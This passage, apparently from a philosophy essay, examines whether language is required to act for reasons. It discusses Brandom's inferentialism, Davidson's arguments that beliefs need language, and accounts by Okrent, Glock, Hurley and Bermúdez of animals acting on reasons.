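Brandom calls such an inference material, meaning that it is good because of what its non-logical words mean. Other examples are the steps from "it's scarlet" to "it's red" and from "California lies west of New York" to "New York lies east of California."

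If we add the premise that the match was wet, the two premises together no longer support the conclusion that it lit. In classical logic, by contrast, adding a premise never makes a valid argument invalid, a property logicians call monotonicity. In *Articulating Reasons*, Brandom gives an example in which each added premise reverses the conclusion. A dry, well-made match will light if someone strikes it, but not if it is in a very strong electromagnetic field. If it is also inside a Faraday cage, which blocks the field, it will light, unless there is no oxygen in the room.

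It is hard to find a true and informative premise that the original argument might have left unstated. The premise that dry matches always light when struck is false, as the electromagnetic field shows, and a true version would seem to need an endless list of exceptions. Adding "unless something prevents it" doesn't help much, because it makes the premise almost trivially true.

Ulf Hlobil and Brandom build a formal logic around such cases in *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons* (2024). Topos Institute's *Taking nonlogical concepts seriously* (2024) explains their system with a cat. "It's a cat" is a good reason for "it has four legs", but "it's a cat" and "it lost a leg" together are not. The system therefore drops monotonicity. It also drops a rule that would restore monotonicity with a few mild assumptions. Under that rule, if some premises support A, and the same premises with A added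 support B, then the original premises support B by themselves.

Logical words such as "if" and "not" depend on there already being good and bad inferences. "If A, then B" follows from some premises exactly when B follows from those premises with A added. A claim follows from some premises exactly when its negation is incompatible with them. So "if it's a cat, it has four legs" states an inference that people were already making, and somebody can then deny it. Horty (2026), in a review of *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons*, describes Brandom's approach as combining inferentialism and expressivism. Inferentialism is the view that the content of a sentence depends on what follows from it, what supports it and what it rules out. Expressivism here is the view that logical words are for stating which inferences are good.

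It follows that a creature could reason without any logical words, which ought to make it easier for animals to qualify as reasoners. Animals can learn exceptions. Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a signal for food, but not when a second signal accompanied it, because no food followed the two together. Their expectations changed in the same pattern as the conclusion about the match. Brandom could answer that the second signal changed what the dogs expected without taking away any entitlement to expect it. If so, the pattern can't distinguish reasoning from conditioning, and the distinction depends on entitlement.

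### Whether any two speakers share a concept

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, in *Holism* (1992), raised a different worry about theories that tie meaning to inference. A zoologist infers from "it's a whale" that the animal suckles its young. A child who thinks whales are fish infers that it has gills. If a word's meaning depends on all the inferences a person draws with it, the two mean different things by "whale", and the zoologist isn't contradicting the child when she says "whales aren't fish". Since no two people have exactly the same beliefs, it seems that no two people ever share a concept.

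For Brandom, inferences that depend on facts about the world also matter to meaning, so he can't avoid the problem by saying that only a few inferences do, such as the one from "bachelor" to "unmarried". The inference about the match depends on how matches behave, and the one about the *John B.* depends on which yachts happen to be in the harbour.

Brandom can appeal to norms to explain how a child and a zoologist share the concept of a whale although they infer different things from it. The child has used the public word "whale", so the same norms bind them both, and the zoologist will hold her to more than she realises, including the claim that the animal suckles its young. This is an advantage of explaining content by what people are committed to rather than by what goes on in their heads. However, the child will just as readily hold the zoologist to the claim that whales have gills. Without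 an official score of their commitments, it is hard to say which inferences bind them both, except from the point of view of one or the other.

Brandom accepts this. He requires speakers to be able to move between each other's perspectives, not to have identical contents in mind. The zoologist can say that the child believes of this mammal that it is a fish, using her own word to pick out the animal and the child's to report the belief. Brandom proposes to judge such translations by how fluent a conversation they make possible. That seems about right for the zoologist and the child, who can talk about whales and correct each other, but it makes sharing a concept a matter of degree. It also puts chimpanzees at a disadvantage from the start, since nobody can have a fluent conversation with one, however much it may understand.

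### Grades of concept use

So far the only distinction has been between those who play the game of giving and asking for reasons and those who don't. In *How Analytic Philosophy Has Failed Cognitive Science*, Brandom (2008) draws finer distinctions and blames philosophers for not explaining them to psychologists and computer scientists.

Brandom starts with the difference between labelling and describing. In one example, a wand lights up whenever someone points it at something "grivey". Its owner finds that cats and doorknobs are grivey, and that dogs and microphones are not. She can sort things perfectly, but she doesn't know what she is finding out about them, because nothing follows from something's being grivey. In another example, someone clearing out an attic finds red, yellow and green stickers on the boxes. The stickers are only labels until he learns that the owner wants to throw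 away the boxes with red stickers, keep those with green ones, and look through the rest. They then describe the boxes, because something follows from each colour.

A creature that can describe things may still be unable to consider a description without accepting it. Someone who understands the sentence "If the red light is on, there is a biscuit in the drawer" won't run to the drawer on hearing it if the light is off, and she won't object to the sentence either. She can separate the content of "there is a biscuit in the drawer" from its force, which is what a speaker does with that content, such as asserting it.

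What follows from a claim is easy to confuse with what follows from someone's making it. If John says that a traffic light is red, a listener can infer that the cars facing it ought to stop, and also that John can see it. Only the conclusion about the cars follows from what John said, since the light could be red with nobody watching. The conditional "if the light is red, the cars ought to stop" shows this, because it is true whether or not John has looked. Brandom agrees with Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, that people have to be able to make judgments before they can merely entertain thoughts, and that they learn to entertain a thought by using it in conditionals. Descartes supposed that people entertain thoughts first and then accept or reject them.

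His last distinction is between simple and complex predicates. The word "admired" occurs in "Kant admired Kant", "Rousseau admired Rousseau" and "Kant admired Rousseau", but only the first two share the pattern "*x* admired *x*", which Brandom calls a complex predicate. A person has to see this pattern to understand why "someone admired himself" implies "someone admired someone" but not the other way round. Even elementary arithmetic needs concepts of this sort, for instance to say that every number has a successor.

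Brandom presents these as levels, each presupposing the ones below it. He means that nothing would count as having a higher one without the lower ones, not that children happen to acquire them in this order.

The higher levels make the division between people and animals a little less sharp, since a creature could describe things without yet being able to say "if". But they don't affect the division between labelling and describing, which separates the parrot from the person. Brandom says that learned labels and combinations of them are still labels, so an animal that has learned to pick out red squares but not red circles hasn't begun to describe anything. He doesn't mind if people call labels "concepts", so long as they don't credit the animal with what only descriptions make possible.

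However, he doesn't claim to know which animals are on which side of that line. He asks whether primates can learn to use conditionals, and whether anyone has tried to teach them. He also allows the consequences of a description to be purely practical, such as keeping a box or fleeing from something. A monkey that classifies a shape as a snake and climbs a tree seems to come close to this. Brandom would insist that the classification must give the monkey a reason to climb, not merely make it climb, but this no longer obviously requires a conversation. He defines the levels without mentioning a second speaker, so a solitary creature could meet them if something could be a reason for it. Taken by themselves, the levels therefore fit the norm claim better than the practice claim.

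### Are assertions basic?

Most of Brandom's examples are declarative sentences, which people use to assert things. Kukla and Lance challenge this emphasis in *'Yo!' and 'Lo!'* (2009). They use the term "declarative fallacy" for the assumption that people could have a language consisting only of assertions.

Hanna (2009) explains in a review that *'Yo!' and 'Lo!'* classifies speech acts by who can perform them and whom they affect. Anyone with the evidence can assert that vitamin C has a certain structure, and the assertion then becomes available to everybody. Only the right person can name a building, but it then has that name for everybody. Anyone can remind you of your duty, although the duty is only yours. Only someone with authority can give an order, and it binds only certain people.

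Kukla and Lance call remarks like "Lo, a rabbit!" observatives. A woman who says this expresses her own seeing of the rabbit. Her friend can pass on the information that there is a rabbit, but he can't pass on her seeing it. Someone who calls "Yo!" to another person recognises them as a person who can respond. Kukla and Lance argue that people could not talk to one another about a shared world without being able to do both. If they are right, Brandom has left out how particular people connect language with the world.

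Hanna thinks observatives can't connect language with the world. If "A rabbit!" has no conceptual content, it can't be a reason to believe that there is a rabbit. If it does have conceptual content, it presupposes the language it was meant to connect with the world. This objection is a serious problem for Kukla and Lance's larger aim of explaining how talk can be objective. But it doesn't help Brandom much, because an observative can involve concepts, as Kukla and Lance say it does, and still not be an assertion.

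Beisecker finds their criticism somewhat overblown, since Brandom does recognise other speech acts, including challenges and retractions. In the conversation about the coat, Ann's request for a reason wasn't an assertion, and neither was Ben's withdrawal. Scorekeeping also doesn't depend on giving assertions a privileged place. *Appendix to 'Yo!' and 'Lo!'* (Restall, Kukla and Lance 2009) sketches a version that doesn't privilege them. But the criticism does threaten the idea that a creature without assertions can't have taken even a first step towards language.

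### The gap between people and other animals

Beisecker complains that Brandom leaves a "disquieting chasm" between people and other animals, because even the simplest language Brandom allows contains assertions that speakers could negate or put into conditionals. No other animal seems to have such a language. Beisecker prefers to follow Sellars in supposing that richer kinds of talk grew out of poorer ones.

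Beisecker imagines sociable animals that hoot when they see berries. At first, the others treat the hoots only as signs of berries, as clouds are signs of rain, so a hoot cannot be incorrect. Then they start to punish animals whose hoots lead them to expect berries where there are none. A hoot's meaning now depends on the regularity that the listeners enforce, not on when animals actually hoot, so even if they were all inclined to hoot at some red leaves, they would all be wrong. Later, an animal that hooted because it heard another hoot might pass the blame to that animal, much as Cara sent her challenger to Ann. Beisecker thinks that assertion could have developed from this kind of deference, and he grants Brandom that without assertions the various calls would remain a jumble.

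He borrows Sellars's phrase "anthropological science fiction" for this story, which has the same problem as the hut-dwellers example, since a habit of punishing hoots fits more than one rule. Setting that problem aside, the story describes a stage that Brandom's grades leave out. A hoot can be mistaken, unlike a mere label, but it is not a reason for any other call, so it isn't a description in Brandom's sense either. An animal at this stage would be subject to norms for its calls but unable to reason with those calls. The gap between non-discursive and discursive creatures would then be a series of smaller gaps, and which of them a given species had crossed would be partly an empirical question.

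Brandom doesn't need to deny any of this, because most of his argument concerns what is enough for concept use. He says that any community whose members keep score in the right way would count as using concepts, even if they were extraterrestrials or digital computers. The practice claim is that nothing else would. At the end of the paper he does claim that his structure is necessary as well as sufficient, but only for being interpretable, which he judges by conversation. An animal could have concepts and still fail that test because it can't talk. The microbiologist learned her concepts from other people, but she can notice that her two claims are incompatible while working alone, with nobody there to keep score. Brandom still has to show that a creature that had never talked to anyone couldn't do the same.

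## Arguments that reasons require language or self-consciousness

Donald Davidson argued that a creature that had never talked to anyone would have no beliefs, and so could not notice a conflict between two of them. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he also argued that a person acts intentionally when her beliefs and desires make what she does reasonable. On this view, a creature without beliefs never acts for a reason.

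Brandom needs this conclusion, but Davidson reaches it without Brandom's theory of norms. He doubts that speaking a language is a matter of following rules. If the world had only two speakers, one of Sherpa and one of English, they could still, he says, come to understand each other. Each must be able to interpret the other, but they need not share any conventions.

### Malcolm's dog

Norman Malcolm, who thought that dogs have beliefs, told a story about a dog chasing a neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and goes up a maple. The dog doesn't see this. It paws at the oak and barks into the branches, and anyone watching would say it thinks the cat went up the oak.

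Davidson asks whether a dog that thinks the cat went up the oak also thinks the cat went up the oldest tree nearby, which is the same tree. A person can believe something about a thing described one way but not another. Lois Lane believes that Superman is a hero but not that Clark Kent is, although they are the same man. It's hard even to make sense of the question of which description the dog has in mind.

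One could answer that the dog has a belief about that tree, however it thinks of the tree. Davidson replies that the dog must still think of the tree in some way. To think of it as a tree, the dog needs many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water, have leaves or needles, and burn. No single one of these beliefs is required, but without many of them there is no reason to say that the dog's belief is about trees. The same goes for the dog's beliefs about cats.

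Neither point gives Davidson much support. *Brandom and the brutes* notes that a specific belief need not be a precise one, since someone can believe that many people came to a meeting without any belief about how many. The dog may likewise think of the oak as something that cats can climb and it can't, without having an opinion about whether the tree would burn. Adina Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, points out that it is a fallacy to argue that beliefs need sentences because both have definite contents, since something other than a sentence might have a definite content too. Davidson more or less concedes this. He says his remarks about the dog suggest only that "there probably can't be much thought without language", whereas he wants to show that there can't be any.

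Davidson also admits that people predict what dogs will do by attributing beliefs to them, and have no practical alternative. But someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might predict what one will do by wrongly supposing that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. Successful prediction therefore doesn't prove that a dog has beliefs. The comparison doesn't show that dogs are like missiles either, and Davidson himself says that many animals behave in far more varied ways than missiles do. He therefore needs something that thought requires and only language can supply.

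### What surprise involves

Davidson thinks he has found it in the concept of belief. His argument is about propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or fearing that something is so. Roskies sets it out in three premises:

1. A creature that has propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief has language.

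It follows that a creature without language has no propositional attitudes. The first premise is plausible, since a dog could hardly fear that the cat had got away without believing anything about the cat.

Davidson defends the second premise with an example. He believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket, and is surprised to find no coin. A bang can startle a creature that has no beliefs, but surprise requires noticing a contrast between what one believed and what one believes now. Davidson comes to believe that his earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. He claims that any creature with a general stock of beliefs must be capable of this kind of surprise.

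A creature could believe that there is food in a bowl, look, and stop believing it, without having any thought about its earlier belief. Davidson agrees that this change of belief would not count as surprise, but he doesn't explain why a creature whose beliefs only ever changed in this way would have no beliefs. Malcolm thought his dog was such a creature. In his terminology, it could think that the cat was in the oak, but it could not have the thought that the cat was there, because that would require it to be aware of its own awareness.

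Donald Weiss challenged the third premise with a story about Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet who hatches on Earth and never meets another creature. Arthur has learned that metal softens in fire. One day he heats a new metal, hammers it, and finds it as hard as before. He paces about, sits still for a quarter of an hour, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson complains that Weiss's description begs the question, but he accepts that Arthur has beliefs and reflects on them if he is surprised. Since Arthur has no language, Davidson has to deny that a creature who did all this would be surprised. *Brandom and the brutes* mentions a similar case from Robert Kirk (1967), who imagined a whole species of ingenious engineers with neither language nor society. Such stories don't prove that these creatures are possible, but Davidson needs to explain what is wrong with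 them.

Actual children are a harder case. Roskies asks what it takes to have the concept of belief. On a demanding interpretation, a child must be able to recognize that somebody else has a false belief. In the usual test, a doll puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and a second doll moves it to a box. The experimenter then asks where the first doll will look for the marble, and most children under about four say the box. But two- and three-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny that they believe what they say. If they do believe it but lack the concept of belief, the second premise is false.

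Some psychologists think that much younger children understand false beliefs but fail the test because it demands too much language or self-control. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon (2005) reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when a woman reached for a toy where it really was, although she hadn't seen it being moved there. These infants have hardly any language, so if they have the concept of belief, the third premise is false. Other researchers have struggled to replicate such findings, and Roskies allows that the infants may have something less than full beliefs about beliefs. But Davidson's argument fails whether or not the infants have the concept of belief.

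Davidson probably had a less demanding concept in mind, an understanding that things may not be as one takes them to be. Roskies argues that infants have this understanding too, because they can be surprised. Karen Wynn (1992) showed five-month-olds a toy, hid it behind a screen, and put a second toy behind the screen. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. This is good evidence that they expected two toys, but weaker evidence that they were surprised in Davidson's sense, since an infant could look longer at something unexpected without thinking that she had been wrong. Davidson could therefore say that the infants were only startled, but he would then need a way to distinguish surprise from being startled that doesn't rely only on what creatures say.

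### Being wrong by one's own lights

Davidson's 1995 essay *The Problem of Objectivity* relies more on error than on surprise. An earthworm that eats poison has not mistaken it for food, Davidson writes in *Problems of Rationality* (2004). The poison simply made it eat. He reserves the word "concept" for creatures that can make mistakes from their own point of view, not just from an observer's. If telling things apart were enough, he argues, earthworms would have the concepts of dry and moist, and sunflowers those of day and night.

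This is also an answer to Millikan. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet may have failed by the standard of what its visual system is for, but the frog could not recognise that standard. Davidson holds that recognising that one may be wrong requires a grasp of truth, and that anything that has one concept, or can make one judgment, already has this grasp.

The comparison with sunflowers is incomplete, because an animal that goes back to check a hiding place may be treating its first response as open to correction, even if it can't think about truth in general. Whether any animals do this is a matter for experiment. Davidson accepts that cases fall on a continuum and that there's little point in deciding exactly where thought begins, which fits badly with the claim that nothing without language can think.

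Conversation is one way to come to understand error. Two people who disagree about whether a snake is poisonous have to be thinking about the same snake, and each has to think the other is wrong about it. But Davidson needs conversation to be the only way, and he admits, "I confess I do not know how to show this." Instead he offers an analogy. A person bolted to the ground could tell in which direction a tree lay but not how far away it was. If she could move, she could take a second sighting and work out the distance. Davidson calls a conversation about an object "triangulation" because two people who respond both to the object and to each other gain something like that second sighting.

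Triangulation also helps explain what a thought is about. When a child learns the word "cow", the cause of her response could be the cow, the light reaching her eyes, or something in her brain. Couto (2022) explains that on Davidson's account the relevant cause is the cow, because both the child and her teacher are responding to it. This answer is attractive, but two apes watching the same leopard and each other also share a cause. Roskies objects that joint action might play the same role as conversation. She adds that another creature can give me a second point of view only if I already take that creature to be part of the world outside me, so I can't first get the idea of such a world from triangulation.

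Couto proposes reading Davidson as arguing only that nobody could ever confirm that creatures without language think. This is hard to reconcile with Davidson's stated thesis that "a creature cannot have a thought unless it has language". But Davidson leaves the last step of his argument unproved, so it could support at most the weaker conclusion Couto attributes to him.

### Stepping back

McDowell's argument begins with reasons rather than beliefs. He thinks that responding to a reason as a reason requires the ability to step back and question it, which people acquire with language. In *Mind and World* (1994) he calls this ability "second nature", which he connects with Aristotle's account of how upbringing forms a person's character. Babies are born as animals like any others, and learn to recognise reasons as they grow up in a language and a tradition. McDowell thinks this requires nothing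 supernatural.

Most of the time, though, people act without stepping back to assess their reasons. A woman who sees a van coming pulls her son off the road, much as a chimpanzee who sees a snake pulls her infant away. The woman could have asked herself whether the van was a reason to act, but she didn't, and it is hard to see how an ability she didn't use makes such a difference to what she did. McDowell can reply that the ability affects how the van appears to her. She sees that it is coming towards her son, which she could state, question or give as her reason. That seems true of the woman, but it doesn't show that the snake can't count as a reason for the chimpanzee in some simpler way.

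Tyler Burge thinks philosophers in this tradition ask too much of perception and belief. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) he criticises the idea, which he finds in Davidson among others, that a creature can represent the physical world only if it can also represent what makes this possible, such as the difference between how things seem and how they are. He appeals to perceptual constancies. For example, a round plate seen at an angle projects an ellipse onto the eye, but the visual system still registers it as round. Many animals have constancies for size, distance or shape. Their perceptual systems distinguish features of the world from what reaches their senses, and can get those features wrong, but the animals don't need to have any thoughts about objectivity. Burge also holds that a small child's perceptual beliefs can be reasonable even though she can't think about what makes them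 reasonable.

Perceptual constancies are strong evidence against the idea that a creature needs the concept of objective truth to perceive an objective world. Davidson could reply that perception is not yet belief, and Burge agrees. But if a creature can misperceive without having a concept of error, Davidson can't simply assume that it needs that concept to have a false belief.

McDowell's position is harder to attack this way, because he accepts that animals perceive their surroundings. He claims only that people have a special kind of perceptual knowledge, in which what they see gives them a reason they can recognise as a reason. Burge and McDowell may therefore agree about what the chimpanzee sees, though they disagree about whether human knowledge is so different from what she has.

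### Endorsing an impulse

Christine Korsgaard's argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) starts from self-consciousness. For example, a man reads an insulting email and wants to send a furious reply. Because he is aware of wanting to, he can ask whether he should. Korsgaard argues that once he can ask this, the strength of his impulse no longer settles what he will do. He needs a reason, and he has one only if he can endorse acting on the impulse.

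Korsgaard thinks that other animals lack this kind of awareness. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018) she says that they act, learn and pursue what is good for them, and that the world appears to them as full of things to eat, flee or look after. She calls them intelligent but not rational, because they don't assess the grounds on which they act. Her argument doesn't require conversation, so a solitary ape without language would meet her condition if it could become aware of one of its own impulses and decide against it.

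Hilary Kornblith doubts that reflection can do what she requires of it. In *On Reflection* (2012), he argues that when people examine their own beliefs and motives, they use psychological processes that are generally no more trustworthy than the ones they are examining. A manager who favours tall candidates may consider whether she is being fair and conclude that the tall man simply has more presence. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings and markedly preferred the pair on the far right. The shoppers explained their choices by the quality of the stockings, and none mentioned the position.

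Kornblith also argues that if an impulse is not good enough to act on until someone has endorsed it, the endorsement should need endorsing too, and so on without end. If an endorsement can be good enough by itself, perhaps some impulses and unreflective beliefs can be too.

Korsgaard's defenders can say that this misunderstands her. Her point is that once the man with the email has asked what to do, he can't leave the decision to his anger, however unreliable his thinking may be. She does not recommend reflection as a way of catching errors. This is right about someone who has asked, but the manager had acted on her preference many times before she questioned it, and the argument doesn't show that she acted for no reason then. Korsgaard would say that a self-conscious person implicitly endorses even what she does without thinking. But then endorsing is not a separate act of reflection, and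 Korsgaard would need to say more about what it is.

### Reason as part of perceiving and wanting

Matthew Boyle argues in *Additive Theories of Rationality* (2016) that philosophers often picture a rational animal as an ordinary animal with an added power. On this picture, it perceives and wants things much as a dog does, but it can also monitor its perceptions and desires and overrule them.

Boyle sees two problems with this picture, which he compares to those of Descartes's dualism of mind and body. The first is explaining how the two parts interact. If a man smells fresh bread and his desire for it is just a push of the kind a dog feels, he can reason only from the fact that something is pushing him, which is not yet a point in favour of eating bread. The second is explaining the unity of the person. The monitoring part seems to be in charge of a hungry animal, as an owner is of a pet,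 so it is unclear why the man should say "I want bread" rather than "it wants bread".

Boyle proposes instead that reason transforms perceiving and wanting. Plants and animals both take in food, but feeding is a different sort of activity in an animal because it involves noticing food and going after it. In the same way, the man's wanting bread already involves seeing something good about eating it, and he can say what that is. His desire needs nothing added to give him a reason. This answers part of Kornblith's objection, since reason is no longer a second process that inspects the first.

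A critic may point out that scientists learn a good deal about human vision by studying monkeys, which would be strange if human perception were entirely different. Boyle can accept that the mechanisms are largely the same and still say that a person does something different with them. Davidson grouped human infants with snails because neither has beliefs. Boyle has an attractive alternative, since he can say that an infant is an immature animal of a rational kind.

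Even if Boyle is right about people, dogs might still act for reasons. He describes how wanting something gives a person a reason, but a dog's desires might give it reasons in a different way. To rule this out, he would also need to show that only desires transformed by reason can give a creature reasons.

### Being able to say why

In *Human Nature* (2007), Peter Hacker defends the most direct connection between reasons and language. Like Wittgenstein, he examines how people use the relevant words. Unlike Davidson, he thinks a dog that runs to the door can believe that its master is there, because running to the door is a way of showing that belief. But the dog can't believe that its master will be back next Wednesday, because nothing it could do would show that.

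Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, explains this kind of argument by contrasting signs with expressions. Clouds are a sign of rain, and people have learned from experience that rain tends to follow them. An animal's scream expresses its pain, so observers don't have to infer the pain. Hacker argues that people express acting for a reason in a similar way, through what they say when they explain, justify or deliberate. An animal without language can have a purpose, such as getting out of a room, and there can be a reason why it scratches at the door. But Hacker concludes that it can't act for a reason, because only a creature that can give its reasons can do that. Smit's account of how language evolved fits this view, since he treats reasoning and giving reasons as abilities that arose after people began to do things with words.

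However, giving reasons and acting on them seem to be different skills. People who are good at something are often bad at explaining it. *Brandom and the brutes* gives the example of very experienced hunters, who can be remarkably inarticulate about what they are doing. A hunter may turn left because of the wind and be unable to say so. The shoppers with the stockings, by contrast, readily gave reasons that probably had little to do with their choices.

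Hacker can reply that the hunter can give reasons in general, even if he can't give this one. Someone who has lost most of his language is a harder case for Hacker. Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal (2000) studied a man whose brain damage had left him unable to understand or produce sentences, but who could still work out causes and predict what people with false beliefs would do. It would be odd to say that he had stopped acting for reasons. Hacker could say that the man had learned to reason while he could still talk. But then language is how people come to act for reasons, not part of what acting for a reason is, and it is an open question whether a creature could come to do so without language.

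### What the Tortoise said

Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) raises a difficulty for anyone who thinks that reasoning always involves judging that one's reasons are good. The Tortoise takes three statements from a proof by Euclid and has Achilles write them in his notebook:

A. Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

B. The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

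Z. The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but doesn't yet accept that if they are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks him to accept this as well, and writes it down as C. The Tortoise accepts C, then asks why he should accept Z just because he accepts A, B and C. Achilles has to write down that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and the list keeps growing without the Tortoise ever accepting Z.

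At some point a thinker has to move from premises to a conclusion without first judging that the move is a good one, or she would need an endless series of judgments. Brandom uses this regress, which he credits to Carroll, against the idea that all norms are explicit rules. It is also a problem for one way of arguing for the reasons claim. In *What Is Inference?*, Paul Boghossian (2014) holds that someone infers a conclusion only if she takes her premises to support it and draws it because of that. If "taking" means making a further judgment, nobody ever infers anything. The same goes for acting. Suppose a cook could fetch a cloth because the pan is hot only after judging that the heat is a reason to fetch one. She would then also have to judge that this judgment is a reason to fetch one, and so on, and would never fetch the cloth.

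McDowell avoids the regress because he requires only that the cook be able to ask whether the heat is a reason. Boyle avoids it because he takes her grasp of the reason to be part of what moves her, not a separate judgment. But both accept that a person can respond to a reason without first judging that it is one, so they can't rule out the chimpanzee with the snake merely because she makes no such judgment. They have to explain why a creature must be able to question reasons in order to act on one.

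## Accounts of acting for reasons without language

Several philosophers hold that a creature can act on a reason without being able to question it, but they disagree about what acting on a reason does require. One example helps compare their views. A chimpanzee strips the leaves off a stem and carries it to a termite mound that she can't yet see. The stem turns out to be too thick for the hole. She drops it, fetches a thinner one and uses it to catch termites to eat. Wild chimpanzees behave in similar ways.

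An observer might credit her with any of four things, each more demanding than the one before:

1. She reacts to causes. Something in her surroundings makes her move, as damp makes iron rust.
2. She reacts to what is in fact a reason. The thickness of the stem counts in favour of fetching another, and she fetches another because the stem is thick.
3. She responds to a reason as a reason. She fetches another stem because she takes the thickness of the first to count in favour of doing so.
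4. She is answerable for fetching another stem.

This ladder ranks creatures rather than single acts. The cook who grabbed somebody's shirt without thinking did it for no reason. She is answerable for it only because she is the kind of creature that can respond to reasons.

Reacting to what is in fact a reason is a weak condition for acting for a reason. Light causes a young sunflower to turn towards it, which is good for the plant, but few people would say that the light was the sunflower's reason for turning. Anyone who thinks the chimpanzee acts for a reason has to add a further requirement, though a weaker one than McDowell's ability to step back.

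### Goals and facts

Mark Okrent (2010), in *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*, argues that an animal's reasons depend on its goals. He compares a lion with an iron bar. The bar responds to its surroundings more reliably, because it rusts whenever there is water vapour, whereas a lion near a buffalo may crouch, circle round it or go to sleep, depending on her goal. Following Aristotle, Okrent holds that there is a reason for an animal to do something only if doing it would help the animal reach a goal. The reason is the animal's own if the act would help in the situation as the animal perceives it. So a lion that is wrong about where the buffalo is can still have a reason to crouch.

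On Okrent's view, animals have goals because they have to keep themselves alive. He also uses goals to answer Davidson, who asked under what description a dog thinks of the oak it is barking at. A lion whose meat is poisoned wants it as meat, not as poison, because she is trying to eat. This answer works well for the meat but less well for the oak, since many descriptions of the tree would serve a dog equally well in a chase.

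Okrent thinks an animal acts for reasons if it adjusts to new circumstances in new ways and can correct its mistakes. He thinks having goals isn't enough, because plants and wasps have goals but don't act for reasons. The chimpanzee who swaps a thick stem for a thin one seems to meet this standard.

Okrent also argues that Brandom's rules presuppose goals. Brandom traces the first norms to a community that punishes certain acts. If punishing someone just meant doing whatever makes her less likely to repeat the act, then whatever people did afterwards would result from their punishments, and Okrent concludes that nothing they did could break the rule. Real punishment is an attempt to give someone what she wants to avoid, and it can fail if the punisher is wrong about what she wants. So creatures must want things before they can have rules. Brandom can accept this, since he allows that animals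 pursue goals. The argument shows that rules require wants, but not that wants alone give a creature reasons.

Hans-Johann Glock, in *Can Animals Act for Reasons?* (2009), starts from the view that reasons are facts. *Can affordances be reasons* (2023) attributes this view to Glock, Maria Alvarez and Jonathan Dancy, and contrasts it with the view, which many philosophers have held, that a reason for acting is a desire paired with a belief. If reasons are facts, a thirsty man's reason for going to the fridge is that there is a drink in it, not his belief that there is. Likewise, a chimpanzee's reason for using a stem is a fact about the stem. She must act in the light of that fact, but she needn't be able to state it or reflect on it. Glock also requires her behaviour to be flexible, not innate or rigidly triggered.

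Geert Keil, in *Beyond Assimilationism and Differentialism*, doubts that treating reasons as facts helps show that animals act for reasons. A fact can't move an agent who doesn't notice it, so Glock has to say that agents act in the light of facts "as A sees them", where A is the agent. Whether the chimpanzee acts for a reason then depends on how it sees the stem, and Davidson's arguments were about how an animal could see anything as being so. Keil is right that calling reasons facts doesn't settle whether animals have them, but it does refute the argument that an animal can't have a reason because it can't have the sentence that states it.

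### Reasons that work in only one setting

Susan Hurley first defended the claim that animals can act for reasons in *Animal action in the space of reasons* (2003) and developed the case in *Making sense of animals*. She requires that an animal's goals and perceptions combine flexibly, so that it can pursue one goal by several means and use one means for several goals, and that the animal be able to make mistakes. An animal can meet both requirements without concepts, by which she means the ability to take a thought apart and reuse its parts in any context.

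Experiments on rats show why flexibility comes in degrees. Rats that press a lever for food press less when pressing stops producing it. But they keep approaching the place where food usually arrives, even when approaching makes the experimenter withhold it. So pressing, unlike approaching, seems to be a means to an end. The pattern reverses if researchers then make the rats associate sugar with nausea. They immediately approach less, but keep pressing for sugar until they taste it again.

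The possibility of error is harder to explain. A thermostat has some flexibility, since it does different things in different conditions to reach the same temperature, but nothing makes it true that it is pursuing one target badly rather than another well. Hurley thinks a more complex system whose functions come from its evolutionary history can make real mistakes. She admits she has no conclusive argument for this, but points out that having concepts doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose someone reasons from "A outranks B, and B outranks C" to "A outranks C", but never reasons this way about the sizes of trees. Has that person misapplied a general rule, or correctly followed one that covers only rank? This is Kripke's puzzle again, which arises for speakers as much as for apes.

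Hurley thinks animals may have reasons in some settings that they can't use in others. She calls these settings "islands of practical rationality". Her main example is Sheba, a chimpanzee who worked with the psychologist Sarah Boysen. When Sheba pointed to one of two dishes of sweets, another chimpanzee got that dish and Sheba got the other. She kept pointing to the larger number of sweets and so got the smaller. Boysen then replaced the sweets with numerals, which Sheba already knew. Sheba immediately began choosing the smaller numeral, but she went back to choosing the larger number when Boysen brought back the sweets.

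Sheba may have understood the task all along but been unable to stop herself from pointing at the bigger pile. Hurley prefers to say that the numerals made a reason available to her. In a later study of five chimpanzees, Boysen and her colleagues paired sweets with a numeral. If self-control were the problem, the sweets should have been especially hard to resist beside a numeral, but three of the five chimpanzees did as well as they had with two numerals. The other two did no better than chance. This evidence is weak, but Hurley only needs Sheba to illustrate what a reason confined to one setting would look like.

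Kim Sterelny, in *Charting control-space*, agrees with Hurley that there are many possibilities between an intentional agent and a creature of habit, but he doubts that the everyday vocabulary of beliefs and desires is the right way to describe them. The rats' behavior gives his doubt some support. When a rat presses a lever for sugar but no longer approaches the sugar, it is unclear whether the rat wants it. The everyday vocabulary fits the chimpanzee with the stem much better.

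### Reasoning without "if" and "not"

Hurley's account requires little inference from an animal. José Luis Bermúdez, in *Thinking Without Words* (2003), argues that animals can reason in steps resembling those of elementary logic. He replaces negation with pairs of contrary properties, such as presence and absence. A lion can think that the gazelles are absent from the waterhole without negating the thought that they are there. It can also use its grasp of a causal connection, such as that noise makes gazelles leave, in place of a conditional, which joins two complete thoughts. When it hears noise at the waterhole, it can conclude that the gazelles are absent.

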